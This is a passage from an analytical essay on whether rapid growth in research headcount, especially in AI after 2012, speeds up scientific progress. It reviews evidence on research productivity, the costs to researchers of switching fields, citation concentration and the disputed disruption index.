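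Those 20 newcomers add 100 units, and the other 980 add about 544. The field's total output rises by 64%, but output from people at the core level rises by only 20%. If breakthroughs come from the core, a forecaster who looks at total output will expect more than three times as much extra progress as there will be.

| Newcomers at core level | Rise in total output | Rise in core-level output |
|---|---|---|
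| 0% | 56% | 0% |
| 2% | 64% | 20% |
| 5% | 78% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

If 10% of the newcomers can do core-level work, they are as good as the existing researchers, and everything doubles. The selection argument therefore depends on that percentage, which nobody can work out from headcount alone. It also depends on whether breakthroughs come only from the core. If they depend on total output instead, even the boom with no core-level newcomers raises the rate of breakthroughs by more than half.

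The example also assumes that the newcomers have no effect on the original 100. If reviewing and supervision reduce those people's output by a tenth, the field loses 50 units, and the 20% gain in core-level output shrinks to 10%. If the boom instead funds assistants who make them a tenth more productive, the gain grows to 30%. The effect on the existing core could therefore be positive or negative, and could matter about as much as the newcomers.

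One participant in an online forum exchange applied the selection argument to AI, but doubted that a few people have most of the ideas. They guessed that the top 1% of researchers have perhaps 10% of the ideas, and that new funding would attract many people who end up in the top tenth.

The participant made clear that these were guesses. The reply suggested instead comparing total research effort with total output over time, as Bloom and colleagues had done for computer chips. The first participant found the comparison with chips only partly convincing, because AI seemed to offer many more unexplored directions than fitting transistors onto a chip. They proposed testing this by measuring how widely papers at the main conferences cite other work and how many different institutions set new benchmark records. The objection seems sensible, because in the random-choice example, the same number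 of researchers would duplicate each other's work less in a field with 10,000 open questions than in one with 100.

### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. To measure how much research it took to sustain this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They found that research effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971, while the growth rate of transistor counts had hardly changed, so by their measure research had become 18 times less productive.

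The 18-fold increase is in what Bloom and colleagues call the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the average pay of college-educated men. Other ways of counting the industry's spending gave increases of between 8 and 26 times. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example of how the effective number can differ from a headcount. If an industry spends $20 million on research and a scientist earns $20,000, it has 1,000 effective researchers. But if half of the money goes on equipment and materials, it employs only 500 scientists.

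Dividing by pay should also correct for weaker recruits, because a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to the total. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, doubt that it corrects for much. They point to Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was about 1.2 times the average for male graduates, but he was surely worth more than 1.2 ordinary engineers. If the chip industry later lost engineers like him to software firms, its research spending could have grown 18-fold while its supply of talent grew by much less.

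The chip figures don't show whether the extra researchers achieved anything, because the formula fits them under opposite assumptions. If λ is 0 and φ is 1, transistor counts grow by a constant percentage no matter how many people work on them, so the staff of 1971 could have produced the same growth alone. If λ is 1, the same data imply a φ of about 0.8, and every extra researcher was needed. Without them, by this arithmetic, transistor counts would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of more than a million-fold.

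The second reading is more plausible, because firms don't usually increase their research budgets 18-fold to get nothing. But each firm might have spent the money to keep up with its rivals, even if the industry would have done nearly as well with less. The firms also treated Moore's law as a target and hired whoever they needed to meet it, so the history shows how much effort went into steady progress, but not what would have happened if the headcount had doubled for an unrelated reason, such as fashion.

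Bloom and colleagues estimated how quickly progress makes further progress harder in several cases, and the effect was milder for semiconductors than for all the others except one measure of cotton yields. Productivity per chip researcher still fell quickly because research effort grew so quickly, presumably because better chips were worth a great deal of money. A boom in another field can likewise be well worth it even if output per researcher falls.

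### Steady progress from growing effort

Alexander argued that the chip result should not have surprised anyone. In his view, steady progress from exponentially growing effort is the normal pattern, and expecting progress to rise in proportion to effort leads to absurd predictions. The American economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and research effort has since grown about 25 times. If economic growth had risen in proportion, it would now be about 50% a year. Wilhelm Wundt and a few colleagues, who started experimental psychology, might have found ten insights worth a page in an introductory textbook. There are now around 100,000 experimental psychologists, and nobody expects them to find 100,000 such insights.

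He thought this was mainly because easy discoveries were running out. In the seventeenth century, an alchemist discovered phosphorus by experimenting with urine. To make element 117, an international team had to ship a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia and bombard it in a particle accelerator. This produced a few atoms, which lasted a fraction of a second.

Jones's formula predicts the same pattern whenever φ is below 1. Ekerdt and Wu show in a 2026 appendix to their paper that the stock of ideas eventually grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research labor. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4, so if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. A single doubling of headcount temporarily speeds up progress and leaves the stock of ideas permanently larger, but growth then returns to its previous long-run rate.

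Few economists would now dispute this much. Paul Romer won a Nobel prize partly for a 1990 model in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. But in a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he said Jones was right to add some kind of diminishing returns.

Some of Alexander's examples are weaker than they look. An introductory textbook has a limited number of pages, so the number of insights "worth a page" can't grow 10,000-fold, whatever psychologists discover. More importantly, his cases mostly span generations, which is long enough for φ to have a large effect. They rule out progress being strictly proportional to the number of researchers over a century, but a field could be far from proportional and still gain a lot from a ten-year boom. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would still produce ideas ten times as fast at first.

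He also answered the selection argument with long-run history. The world's population has grown enormously since ancient Greece, he argued, so there should be more geniuses as well as more careerists, and a shortage of geniuses can't explain why progress hasn't sped up in proportion. This is a good reply over two thousand years but a poor one over five, because a boom can't increase the number of potential geniuses, only change which subject they choose.

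### Percentages or transistors

The claim that chip research became less productive depends on measuring progress in percentages. An increase of 35% adds 350 transistors to a chip that has 1,000, and 350 million to a chip that has a billion. Guzey and colleagues redid the calculation assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, and found that productivity rose by a factor of 64,197 over the period in which Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold fall.

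Crop yields are a less dramatic example of the same problem. According to Clancy, American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Research productivity looks constant if we measure growth in bushels, but it appears to fall by a third if we measure growth in percentages, because 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of a yield of 100 and only 1% of a yield of 150.

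Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching measures. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for chips and crops, but for medicine they counted years of life saved, because life expectancy had risen in roughly a straight line. If an economist chooses a measure on which progress looks steady, any growth in research effort will automatically look like falling productivity.

In a written response to the criticism, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit, and said they chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially. They said their main finding survived, because if even straight-line progress takes ever more research, exponential progress must be getting harder still. Michael Webb, a co-author, has also given a physical reason to use percentages for chips. A new material that lets engineers fit 5% more transistors into the same area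 will do so whether the chip started with a hundred or a million.

Webb's reason is persuasive for chips, because components shrink by a proportion of their size, but it wouldn't be for a field whose results don't multiply each other. Neither measure counts breakthroughs. Most of the ideas behind Moore's law were refinements that let the industry keep going in the same direction. The industry could have had as many breakthroughs per researcher in 2014 as in 1971, or far fewer, and transistor counts would be the same.

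Clancy found that the two sides mostly agree about the data. In nearly every area measured, sustaining a constant percentage rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. They disagree about whether to call that "ideas getting harder to find", and the evidence doesn't show whether the increase comes from nature or from the way institutions organize research.

### Equipment and compute per person

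Researchers also need equipment, whose effect Jones's formula includes in δ. If a laboratory doubles its staff but buys no new processors, each person can run half as many experiments. As an illustration, if the rate of new ideas were proportional to the square root of headcount times the square root of the number of processors, doubling the staff alone would multiply the rate by about 1.41, while doubling both would double it.

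This can badly mislead anyone who estimates λ from a boom. If headcount doubles while the number of processors grows tenfold, the rate rises about 4.5 times. An economist who looked only at headcount would conclude that λ is above 2 and that researchers make each other much more productive, when most of the gain came from the hardware. The opposite mistake is possible where students arrive faster than equipment, because the shortage of machines will make the students look untalented.

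MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the same limit on artificial researchers, whose extra thinking becomes less useful if laboratories, equipment and experiments don't grow with it. They expect abundant thinking to make up for part of the shortage, since researchers can design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. Human researchers can do the same, and a graduate student with one processor may learn a lot from a small model. But some findings only appear at full scale, and having more people waiting for the result doesn't shorten a three-month training run that fills a laboratory's computers.

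## Who joins a field during a boom, and how good is their work?

When an imaginary field doubled from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, the number of extra breakthroughs depended mostly on how many newcomers could do core-level work. That probably depends on where the newcomers come from. A physicist who takes up neural networks at forty has twenty years of knowledge, but much of it is about another subject. A student starting a doctorate in machine learning has little expertise of any kind, but doesn't have to give up another field. A boom often starts with a new method, so researchers already in the field must also choose whether to adopt it or carry on as before.

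### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured what happens when researchers change direction, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They looked at which journals a paper cites and compared them with the journals that its author had cited over the previous three years. If r is the list of how often the new paper cites each journal, and s is the same list for the earlier papers, then

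pivot size = 1 − (r · s) / (|r| |s|)

The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a biologist's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B four times and journal C three times. The fraction is 160 / (50 × 5), or 0.64, so her pivot size is 0.36. For a paper with several authors, the team averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

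A paper counted as high-impact if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This fall in impact, called the pivot penalty, appeared in more than nine out of ten fields.

Moving to a different broad field, such as from physics to computer science, was associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of a high-impact paper. If switchers wrote as many papers as insiders, 1,000 of them would produce about as many high-impact papers as 600 insiders. A field that doubled by recruiting only switchers would therefore produce 60% more high-impact papers, which corresponds to a crowding exponent of about 0.68, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. This calculation is crude because high-impact papers are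 defined as the top 5%, which is always the same share of the total. We can use that measure to compare newcomers with insiders, but not to judge whether the field as a whole is finding more.

The penalty may also be temporary. The study compares each new paper with its author's recent work, so the pivots of a physicist who has worked on neural networks for four years look small again. Hill and colleagues found a similar result when they compared papers with each author's whole earlier career, but Dashun Wang, who co-led the study, told Physics World only that changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially".

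### Is it the move or the person?

Weaker researchers may change topics more often. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, papers with the largest possible pivot were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be high-impact than those with the smallest when compared across all authors, but only 4.1 points less likely when compared with the same author's other papers. So a little under half of the penalty in that sample came from differences between people.

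Alternatively, the switcher's paper may be just as good, but fewer people read it because nobody in the new field has heard of her. If so, the penalty should shrink a lot when the same person publishes both papers in the same journal, where the readers are more alike. It shrank by about a quarter, to 3.1 points. I wouldn't treat that quarter as a measure of reputation, though. A general journal has readers in many fields, and comparing papers within one journal hides some real differences in quality because the editors have already rejected the worst papers.

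Two other results suggest that reputation is a minor cause. Researchers in their first three years have little reputation to lose, but their penalty was at least as large as the penalty for those with ten or more years of experience. Patents that took an inventor further from earlier work also raised the owner's share price by less on the day they were issued, and investors presumably care very little whether an inventor is well known among specialists.

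People may still be moving because their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers who had to move for an outside reason. They studied 18,505 people who had built on someone else's paper, citing it repeatedly, before a journal retracted it. After the retraction, these researchers' pivots grew by 0.037 compared with those of similar researchers, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

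The drop is in the direction the pivot penalty predicts, but it is too big for the penalty alone to explain. At 4.1 points for a full pivot, a move of 0.037 should produce a drop of about 0.15 points. Either forced moves go much worse than chosen ones, or a retraction harms researchers in other ways, for example by making the whole topic look suspect. People who join a boom are drawn to an attractive topic, so the retraction result may apply less to them than to researchers fleeing a failed idea.

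### A sudden pull into one subject

COVID-19 is a closer match for a boom. In 2020, scientists from nearly every field began writing about one virus, and some of them moved far from their earlier work. One author who switched from modeling crime patterns to forecasting the epidemic had a pivot of 0.95, while another who had studied a related coronavirus in camels had a pivot of only 0.18.

These papers were too new to judge by citations, so the team scored each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had reached the top 5%. COVID-19 papers scored better than average on this measure. Interest in the virus was high, and editors at good journals were eager to publish on it. But among the COVID-19 papers, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier research still appeared in weaker journals. This penalty remained regardless of team size or whether the authors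 had new co-authors or a grant.

Larger pivots were associated with publication in weaker journals in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers from 2020. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Citations grow with a field, so a physicist's first neural-network paper may be cited more than her last physics paper without being any better. The fair comparison is between newcomers' papers and those insiders wrote on the same subject in the same year. By that standard, the average newcomer to COVID-19 research did worse than insiders.

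The pivot measure also has a problem in computer science, where much of the best work appears at conferences, because publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who cites ten papers from a conference's 2014 edition and then ten from its 2015 edition appears to have changed subject completely. The three largest fields in which bigger pivots went with *higher* impact were all parts of computing, and Hill and colleagues suspect that the treatment of proceedings is the reason. The larger areas of computer science showed the usual penalty, but the measured size of pivots there is doubtful.

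### The deep-learning shift

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, avoided the problem by comparing what papers were about. They identified 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine-learning conferences of the time, and tracked their papers at the same conferences up to 2022. Most of these researchers had built their careers on statistical methods other than neural networks. In the decade after AlexNet, deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) became the dominant approach in the field.

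For each year, a language model converted the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers, and of everything they had previously published at the two conferences, into numbers that represent their meaning. The researcher's persistence is the similarity between the two sets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. Someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had always studied would count as having moved somewhat away from their earlier work, because their method had changed.

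The central regression was roughly

citation rank = β₁ · persistence + β₂ · persistence (from 2013 on) + controls

Citation rank is a percentile among papers from the same conference and year. The controls include the researcher's results the year before, the number and standing of their co-authors, and how often they had worked together. The regression also removes each person's own average and each year's average, so it tests whether the same person's papers ranked lower in years when they stuck more closely to their old work, rather than whether stubborn people are cited less than flexible people.

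Before 2013, persistence made no detectable difference to citation rank. From 2013 on, ten extra points of persistence were associated with a citation rank 1.8 percentiles lower, but also with 0.28 more papers a year. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015, then mostly widened, and was largest in 2022. People who ignored deep learning therefore didn't fall behind in citations right away, which may be why so many felt safe ignoring it.

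Bao and colleagues also report that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, though this is mainly true of prolific ones. Each extra paper in one year was associated with about three more points of persistence in the next, while ten extra percentiles of citation rank were associated with only 0.15 more. Someone who can reliably get three papers a year accepted has an obvious reason not to spend a year learning something else. Teams that had worked together for a long time also changed less.

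Sticking with the same subject didn't hold back researchers who had picked the right one early. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, didn't need to adapt to deep learning because the field was moving toward the work he already did. Researchers whose pre-2013 work was just above the median in its closeness to deep learning later published about 1.65 papers a year, compared with 1.50 for those just below it.

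### How far to trust the result

The effect is small. A rank 1.8 percentiles lower is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 48th, and the regression accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank that it was meant to explain. Researchers also choose when to move, and they may do so when they have a good idea, which would then produce both the move and the citations.

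In a second test, Bao and colleagues paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 flexible ones who had similar records before 2013. The persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year, a clear difference. Their citation rank was about one percentile lower, which could easily be chance. This test is cruder because it gives each person a single label for the whole decade, but the evidence that persistence raises output is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers citations.

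The number of researchers in the cohort who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of that drop follows from how Bao and colleagues chose the cohort, which included only people who had published by 2012. But if the missing researchers had tried deep learning and failed, leaving them out would make switching to it look better than it was. The penalty for persistence became slightly stronger when the team assumed that everyone who left would have continued at their previous level, and it disappeared when they assumed that all of those people had no impact. They consider the second assumption extreme, and they are probably right, because those who left were mostly less productive to begin with and no more or less persistent than the rest.

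Better work is also hard to separate from more fashionable work. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic removed about a fifth of the penalty. The rest could still partly reflect what reviewers and readers at those conferences liked at the time.

### Why moving hurts in one study and helps in the other

Hill and colleagues describe what usually happens when researchers change direction, while Bao and colleagues describe a period when much of the old expertise was losing its value. Researchers who move are less skilled at the new work and give up whatever their old skills would have earned. Those skills are worth a lot in an ordinary year, but by 2022 expertise in a method that few people still used was worth much less, so researchers had less to lose by leaving it behind.

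The crime modeler who turned to COVID-19 also had to learn a good deal more than a statistician who moved from one kind of machine learning to another. The statistician could still use her mathematics, her programming and her knowledge of what reviewers wanted.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Bao and colleagues only counted papers accepted by ICML or NeurIPS, so failed attempts at deep learning are missing from their data rather than counted as poorly cited papers. The people who moved to deep learning did publish less. Hill and colleagues found something similar in 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest pivots were.

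If we multiply each researcher's number of papers by their citation rank, the persistent researchers still came out ahead after 2013. But those who moved furthest were the most likely to have a citation rank in the top 10%, which matters more for forecasting breakthroughs.

### The case for outsiders

The most hopeful view of a boom is that newcomers see what insiders can't, because they have no reputation tied to the old methods and know things the field doesn't. When a star scientist's death left room in a subfield, outsiders came in and wrote unusually influential papers. Bao and colleagues argue that a shift like deep learning can create similar room while established researchers are still working, because it makes their expertise less valuable.

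That is plausible, but everyone in their study had already published at a top machine-learning conference, so they were not really outsiders. The study is evidence that less established insiders can gain from an upheaval, but we can't infer much about physicists from it.

Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots tend to combine sources that scientists rarely cite together, so outsiders seem to bring unusual ideas. But highly cited papers usually pair an unusual combination with a lot of conventional knowledge, which papers with large pivots tend to lack.

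Outsiders' papers do worse on average, and citations don't support the idea that rare, enormous successes make up for this. Papers with the smallest pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with the largest to pass each citation threshold from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and the gap tended to be wider at the higher thresholds. The penalty for large pivots looked much the same after two, five and ten years.

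Machine learning has still had some very successful switchers. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 paper on how language models improve predictably with size, data and compute, were trained as theoretical physicists. John Jumper, who led the work on the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. All three used what they already knew. Physicists often fit simple curves to messy data, and Jumper had simulated proteins for years. Wang advises switchers to anchor their new work in the conventions of the old field or the new one, as these three did. They are easy to name because they succeeded, so they don't show how switchers usually fare.

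### Students and switchers

Most of this evidence leaves out students who start their careers during a boom. Hill and colleagues needed at least five papers per person to measure a change of direction. A student who begins with neural networks has no earlier research to pivot from, so the pivot penalty is no reason to expect poor work from her.

However, many students change subject when they apply for a doctorate. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants from another discipline were less likely to be admitted. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Those who got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. They had hardly any reputation or professional network to lose, so lack of training in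 the new subject probably explains part of the penalty for changing fields at every age.

A physics graduate who starts a doctorate in machine learning may therefore have more in common with the forty-year-old physicist than with a classmate who studied computer science. But admissions offices only accept applicants they think will cope, so this comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if a department doubled its intake and lowered its standards.

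Evidence on the people who entered machine learning after 2012 is more indirect. The cohort that Bao and colleagues followed excludes them by design, but its members did find new partners. Just after 2013, the teams that published at the two conferences were unusually experienced, and over the following years they brought in more people they had never worked with. Papers by long-standing teams tended to rank lower. Some of the new partners were presumably students who had started out with deep learning and could teach it to senior researchers, but a "new" partner in these data could just as well be a famous professor from another university.

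Individual cases again show what is possible but not how common it is. Alec Radford took up deep learning as an undergraduate early in the boom, never did a doctorate, and became first author on the papers about OpenAI's first two GPT language models. The closest thing to a count comes from physics. Cole and Meyer found that the share of new assistant professors who were cited at all held steady through the hiring boom of the 1960s. Most of those recruits had already trained as physicists under supervisors who knew the subject, but in machine learning after 2012, far more students wanted to learn deep learning than there were people who could teach it.

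## Does crowding make it harder for new ideas to spread?

A newcomer can't redirect a field unless other researchers read their work and build on it. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, a researcher can skim every abstract by reading three a day. If it publishes 100,000, that takes 274 a day, so researchers rely on shortcuts to choose what to read. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that these shortcuts favor work that is already famous, and that publishing too many papers can therefore slow a field's progress.

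### Overload and interference

Part of the problem, on their account, is that readers and reviewers have too much to read, so they judge a new paper by how it relates to papers they already know. An idea that resembles nothing familiar is harder to place, so reviewers are less likely to accept it and other researchers are less likely to cite it. Authors respond by presenting their work as a variation on something famous, or by avoiding very unusual ideas.

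New ideas may also keep each other from spreading. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile if the sand settles after each grain lands, but when grains fall too fast, many small avalanches run into each other and none gets far. An idea that spreads by word of mouth may likewise need several quiet years to become known across a field, and in a crowded field people will have moved on to other new ideas before then.

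"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" tests whether crowding makes it harder for new ideas to spread, using about 90 million papers from 241 fields, published between 1960 and 2014. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of all citations. At 50,000 papers a year they received 3.5%, and at 100,000 they received 5.7%, which is 57 times what they would have received if citations were spread equally. The share going to the least cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

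The ranking of the most cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most cited papers with the ranking a year later, on a scale where 0 means the two orders are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The predicted value rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

Chance probably explains some of that. In a small field, the 50th most cited paper may get only ten citations a year, and three more or fewer can move it many places in the ranking. In a large field, it may get a thousand, so the ranking will be steadier even if readers are just as open to new work.

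A stable list of most-cited papers doesn't have to mean a stagnant field. The most cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure protein. When Chu and Evans wrote, it had topped the list every year since 1982, but they accept that the field has hardly been stagnant. Biologists cite the paper because they use the method, and using it doesn't stop them from having new ideas.

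### Separating size from age

Fields usually grow as they age, so famous papers might become more dominant simply because an older field has settled on what works. To separate the effects of size and age, Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, compared each field with itself over time and adjusted for the calendar year. A tenfold rise in papers then raised the year-to-year rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without those adjustments, the difference is nearly 0.25, so most of the raw pattern comes from age and differences between fields.

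They also tracked individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 0.1%. That is a large increase, since those papers receive between 1.5% and 5.7% of citations. The field's size when an author joined mattered far less than its current size. This is decent evidence for overload, because the same people seem to choose their references differently when there is more to read.

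Chu and Evans can't rule out that a few very useful papers draw researchers into a field, rather than the large number of researchers making a few papers famous. Deep learning after 2012 would fit that explanation, since AlexNet's results gave people a reason to cite the paper and to join the field.

### The dispute over disruption

Citations to famous papers say little about whether new papers contain new ideas. For that, Chu and Evans used the disruption index, which treats a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. The index is

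D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. D ranges from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper, four cite both, and 30 cite only its references, D is 2/40, or 0.05.

The predicted share of papers with a D above zero falls from 49% in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in a field with 100,000. The share that Chu and Evans count as highly disruptive, with a D of at least 0.0256, falls even faster. But the number of disruptive papers still goes up:

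| Papers a year | Disruptive share | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive share | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundredfold rise in papers therefore goes with about 27 times as many disruptive papers and seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers is a proxy for the number of researchers, λ is about 0.7 for disruptive papers and 0.4 for highly disruptive ones. Even at face value, these figures suggest that a larger field produces more disruptive work, but that this work grows much more slowly than the field.

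Missing data can distort results based on the index. In the best-known of these, published in *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since 1945. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 970,000 of the papers had the maximum score of 1. A paper with no recorded references gets that score as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. When the team opened 100 such papers from a similar database, 93 of them did have references, which the database had missed. Such gaps were more common in the records of older papers, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. Once the team removed the papers that scored 1, the decline in the disruptiveness of papers almost disappeared.

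*Nature* published the critique and a reply in August 2026. In a preprint of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) removed every paper without references from their critics' preferred database and still found that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. That fifth included 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which has references, so none were missing from the data.

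The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline, but other critics object to the formula itself. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point out that the number of papers and the length of their reference lists keep growing, which increases R and moves scores toward zero. In the example above, if 190 later papers cited only the references instead of 30, D would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 with no change to the paper itself. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Petersen's team reanalysed the data and claimed that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

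A larger R can't turn a positive score negative, so it doesn't explain the fall from 49% to 13%. Longer reference lists might explain it. Later authors are more likely to cite at least one of 60 references than one of 15, and when they do, the citing paper counts toward B instead of F. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that small teams' shorter reference lists also explain the well-known result that they do more disruptive work.

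Famous references cause a similar problem. The Transformer paper cites Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. A later paper that builds on the Transformer, trains with Adam and cites both makes the Transformer paper look less disruptive. In a field where everyone cites the same few papers, even a very original paper can get a negative score. The fall in disruptive papers may therefore partly reflect famous papers collecting more citations.

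The index has also failed a basic check. Review articles summarize other people's work, so they should be less disruptive than the papers they review. One published test found that they were, but *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) shows that the result reverses after excluding papers with no recorded references, which make up fewer than 2.5% of the total. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), Larrègue and Gingras reject the index altogether because people cite papers for many reasons unrelated to innovation.

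The evidence that citations are more concentrated in large fields doesn't depend on the index, and it is much stronger than the evidence that new papers become less original. For AI, Park and colleagues cite several studies in which disruptiveness rose.

### Computer science after the Transformer

In the October 2026 preprint *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues looked for the effects of crowding in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. James Evans co-wrote both this study and the one with Chu, so it isn't a fully independent test.

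For each paper, Lu and colleagues picked the ten words that best set its abstract apart from others that year. They used a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers were spread over those words. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

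They also assigned 3.7 million researchers to AI, systems or theory each year, according to where they published most. Of 918,862 switches between these subfields, 53.8% ended in AI. The other 46.2% could all have been moves out of AI, so its net gain could have been as small as about eight researchers for every 100 switches. The count goes back to 1990 and includes small shifts, such as a researcher writing two AI papers and one systems paper in one year and the reverse in the next.

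Lu and colleagues describe the typical researcher who moves into AI as mid-career, with the chance of moving peaking at "age 31.8". But their supplement counts age from a researcher's first publication. If the figure uses that definition, the peak comes almost 32 years after first publication, when researchers are nearly sixty.

Reviewers' average self-reported confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. The data cover 45 conferences and workshops, but only ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, appears in every year, and most of the others enter in 2023 or later. Some of the fall could therefore come from the changing mix of venues. The team also rescaled scores separately for each venue. If the rescaling started from the lowest score given at each venue, a 3 out of 5 would have become a 0 at a small workshop where nobody gave a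 lower score.

To study the supply of new ideas, Lu and colleagues treat every noun as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers both that year and the next, and it counts as dead after three years without meeting that test. The share of new nouns rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The total number of living ideas grew along an S-shaped curve after each breakthrough and then fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and much more after the Transformer. The total seems to be bending downward again since large language models took off.

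They conclude that a bigger breakthrough attracts more of a field's attention, which leaves less of the variety that the next breakthrough needs. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. New ideas there rose and fell around the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules, then rose again more weakly around AlphaFold.

### How well the evidence holds up

Nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Attention" was a common word in computer science long before it became the central mechanism of the Transformer, so its new use would not count as a new idea. "COVID", however, would have counted as a new computer-science idea in 2020. The team found similar results when it used phrases instead of single nouns, which gives the findings some support, but a phrase can also be just the name of a new dataset or product. The threshold of ten papers is also easier to reach as a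 field grows, so a boom creates some "new ideas" simply because more papers are published.

The claim that bigger breakthroughs burn out faster depends mainly on two cases, AlexNet and the Transformer. For the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, the team fitted a curve with six adjustable parameters to about six annual counts. A curve that flexible can fit almost any set of six counts, so the good fit is very weak evidence for the claim.

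The apparent downturn since 2022 is even less certain, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Their data come from a December 2025 snapshot, and a database can take months to add new papers. Because a noun must appear in two consecutive years, papers missing from 2025 would make the ideas of 2024 seem to be dying out.

The narrowing of attention is harder to dismiss, but crowding alone doesn't explain its timing. Deep learning grew quickly between 2012 and 2017, and computer science as a whole had been growing for decades, yet the attention Gini didn't move. If growth alone narrowed a field, the Gini should have risen earlier. The Transformer seems to have mattered more, probably because one design worked for text, images and many other things. Researchers who use it for very different purposes will share a lot of vocabulary. Chatbots that help write abstracts may also have made them more alike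 in the last few years.

This kind of convergence can be efficient. If one method is much better than the others, most people should use it, and the harm only appears later if nobody is still working on a replacement. Lu and colleagues argue that this is happening, but they have no measure of how much variety the next breakthrough needs.

### Twenty thousand papers to review

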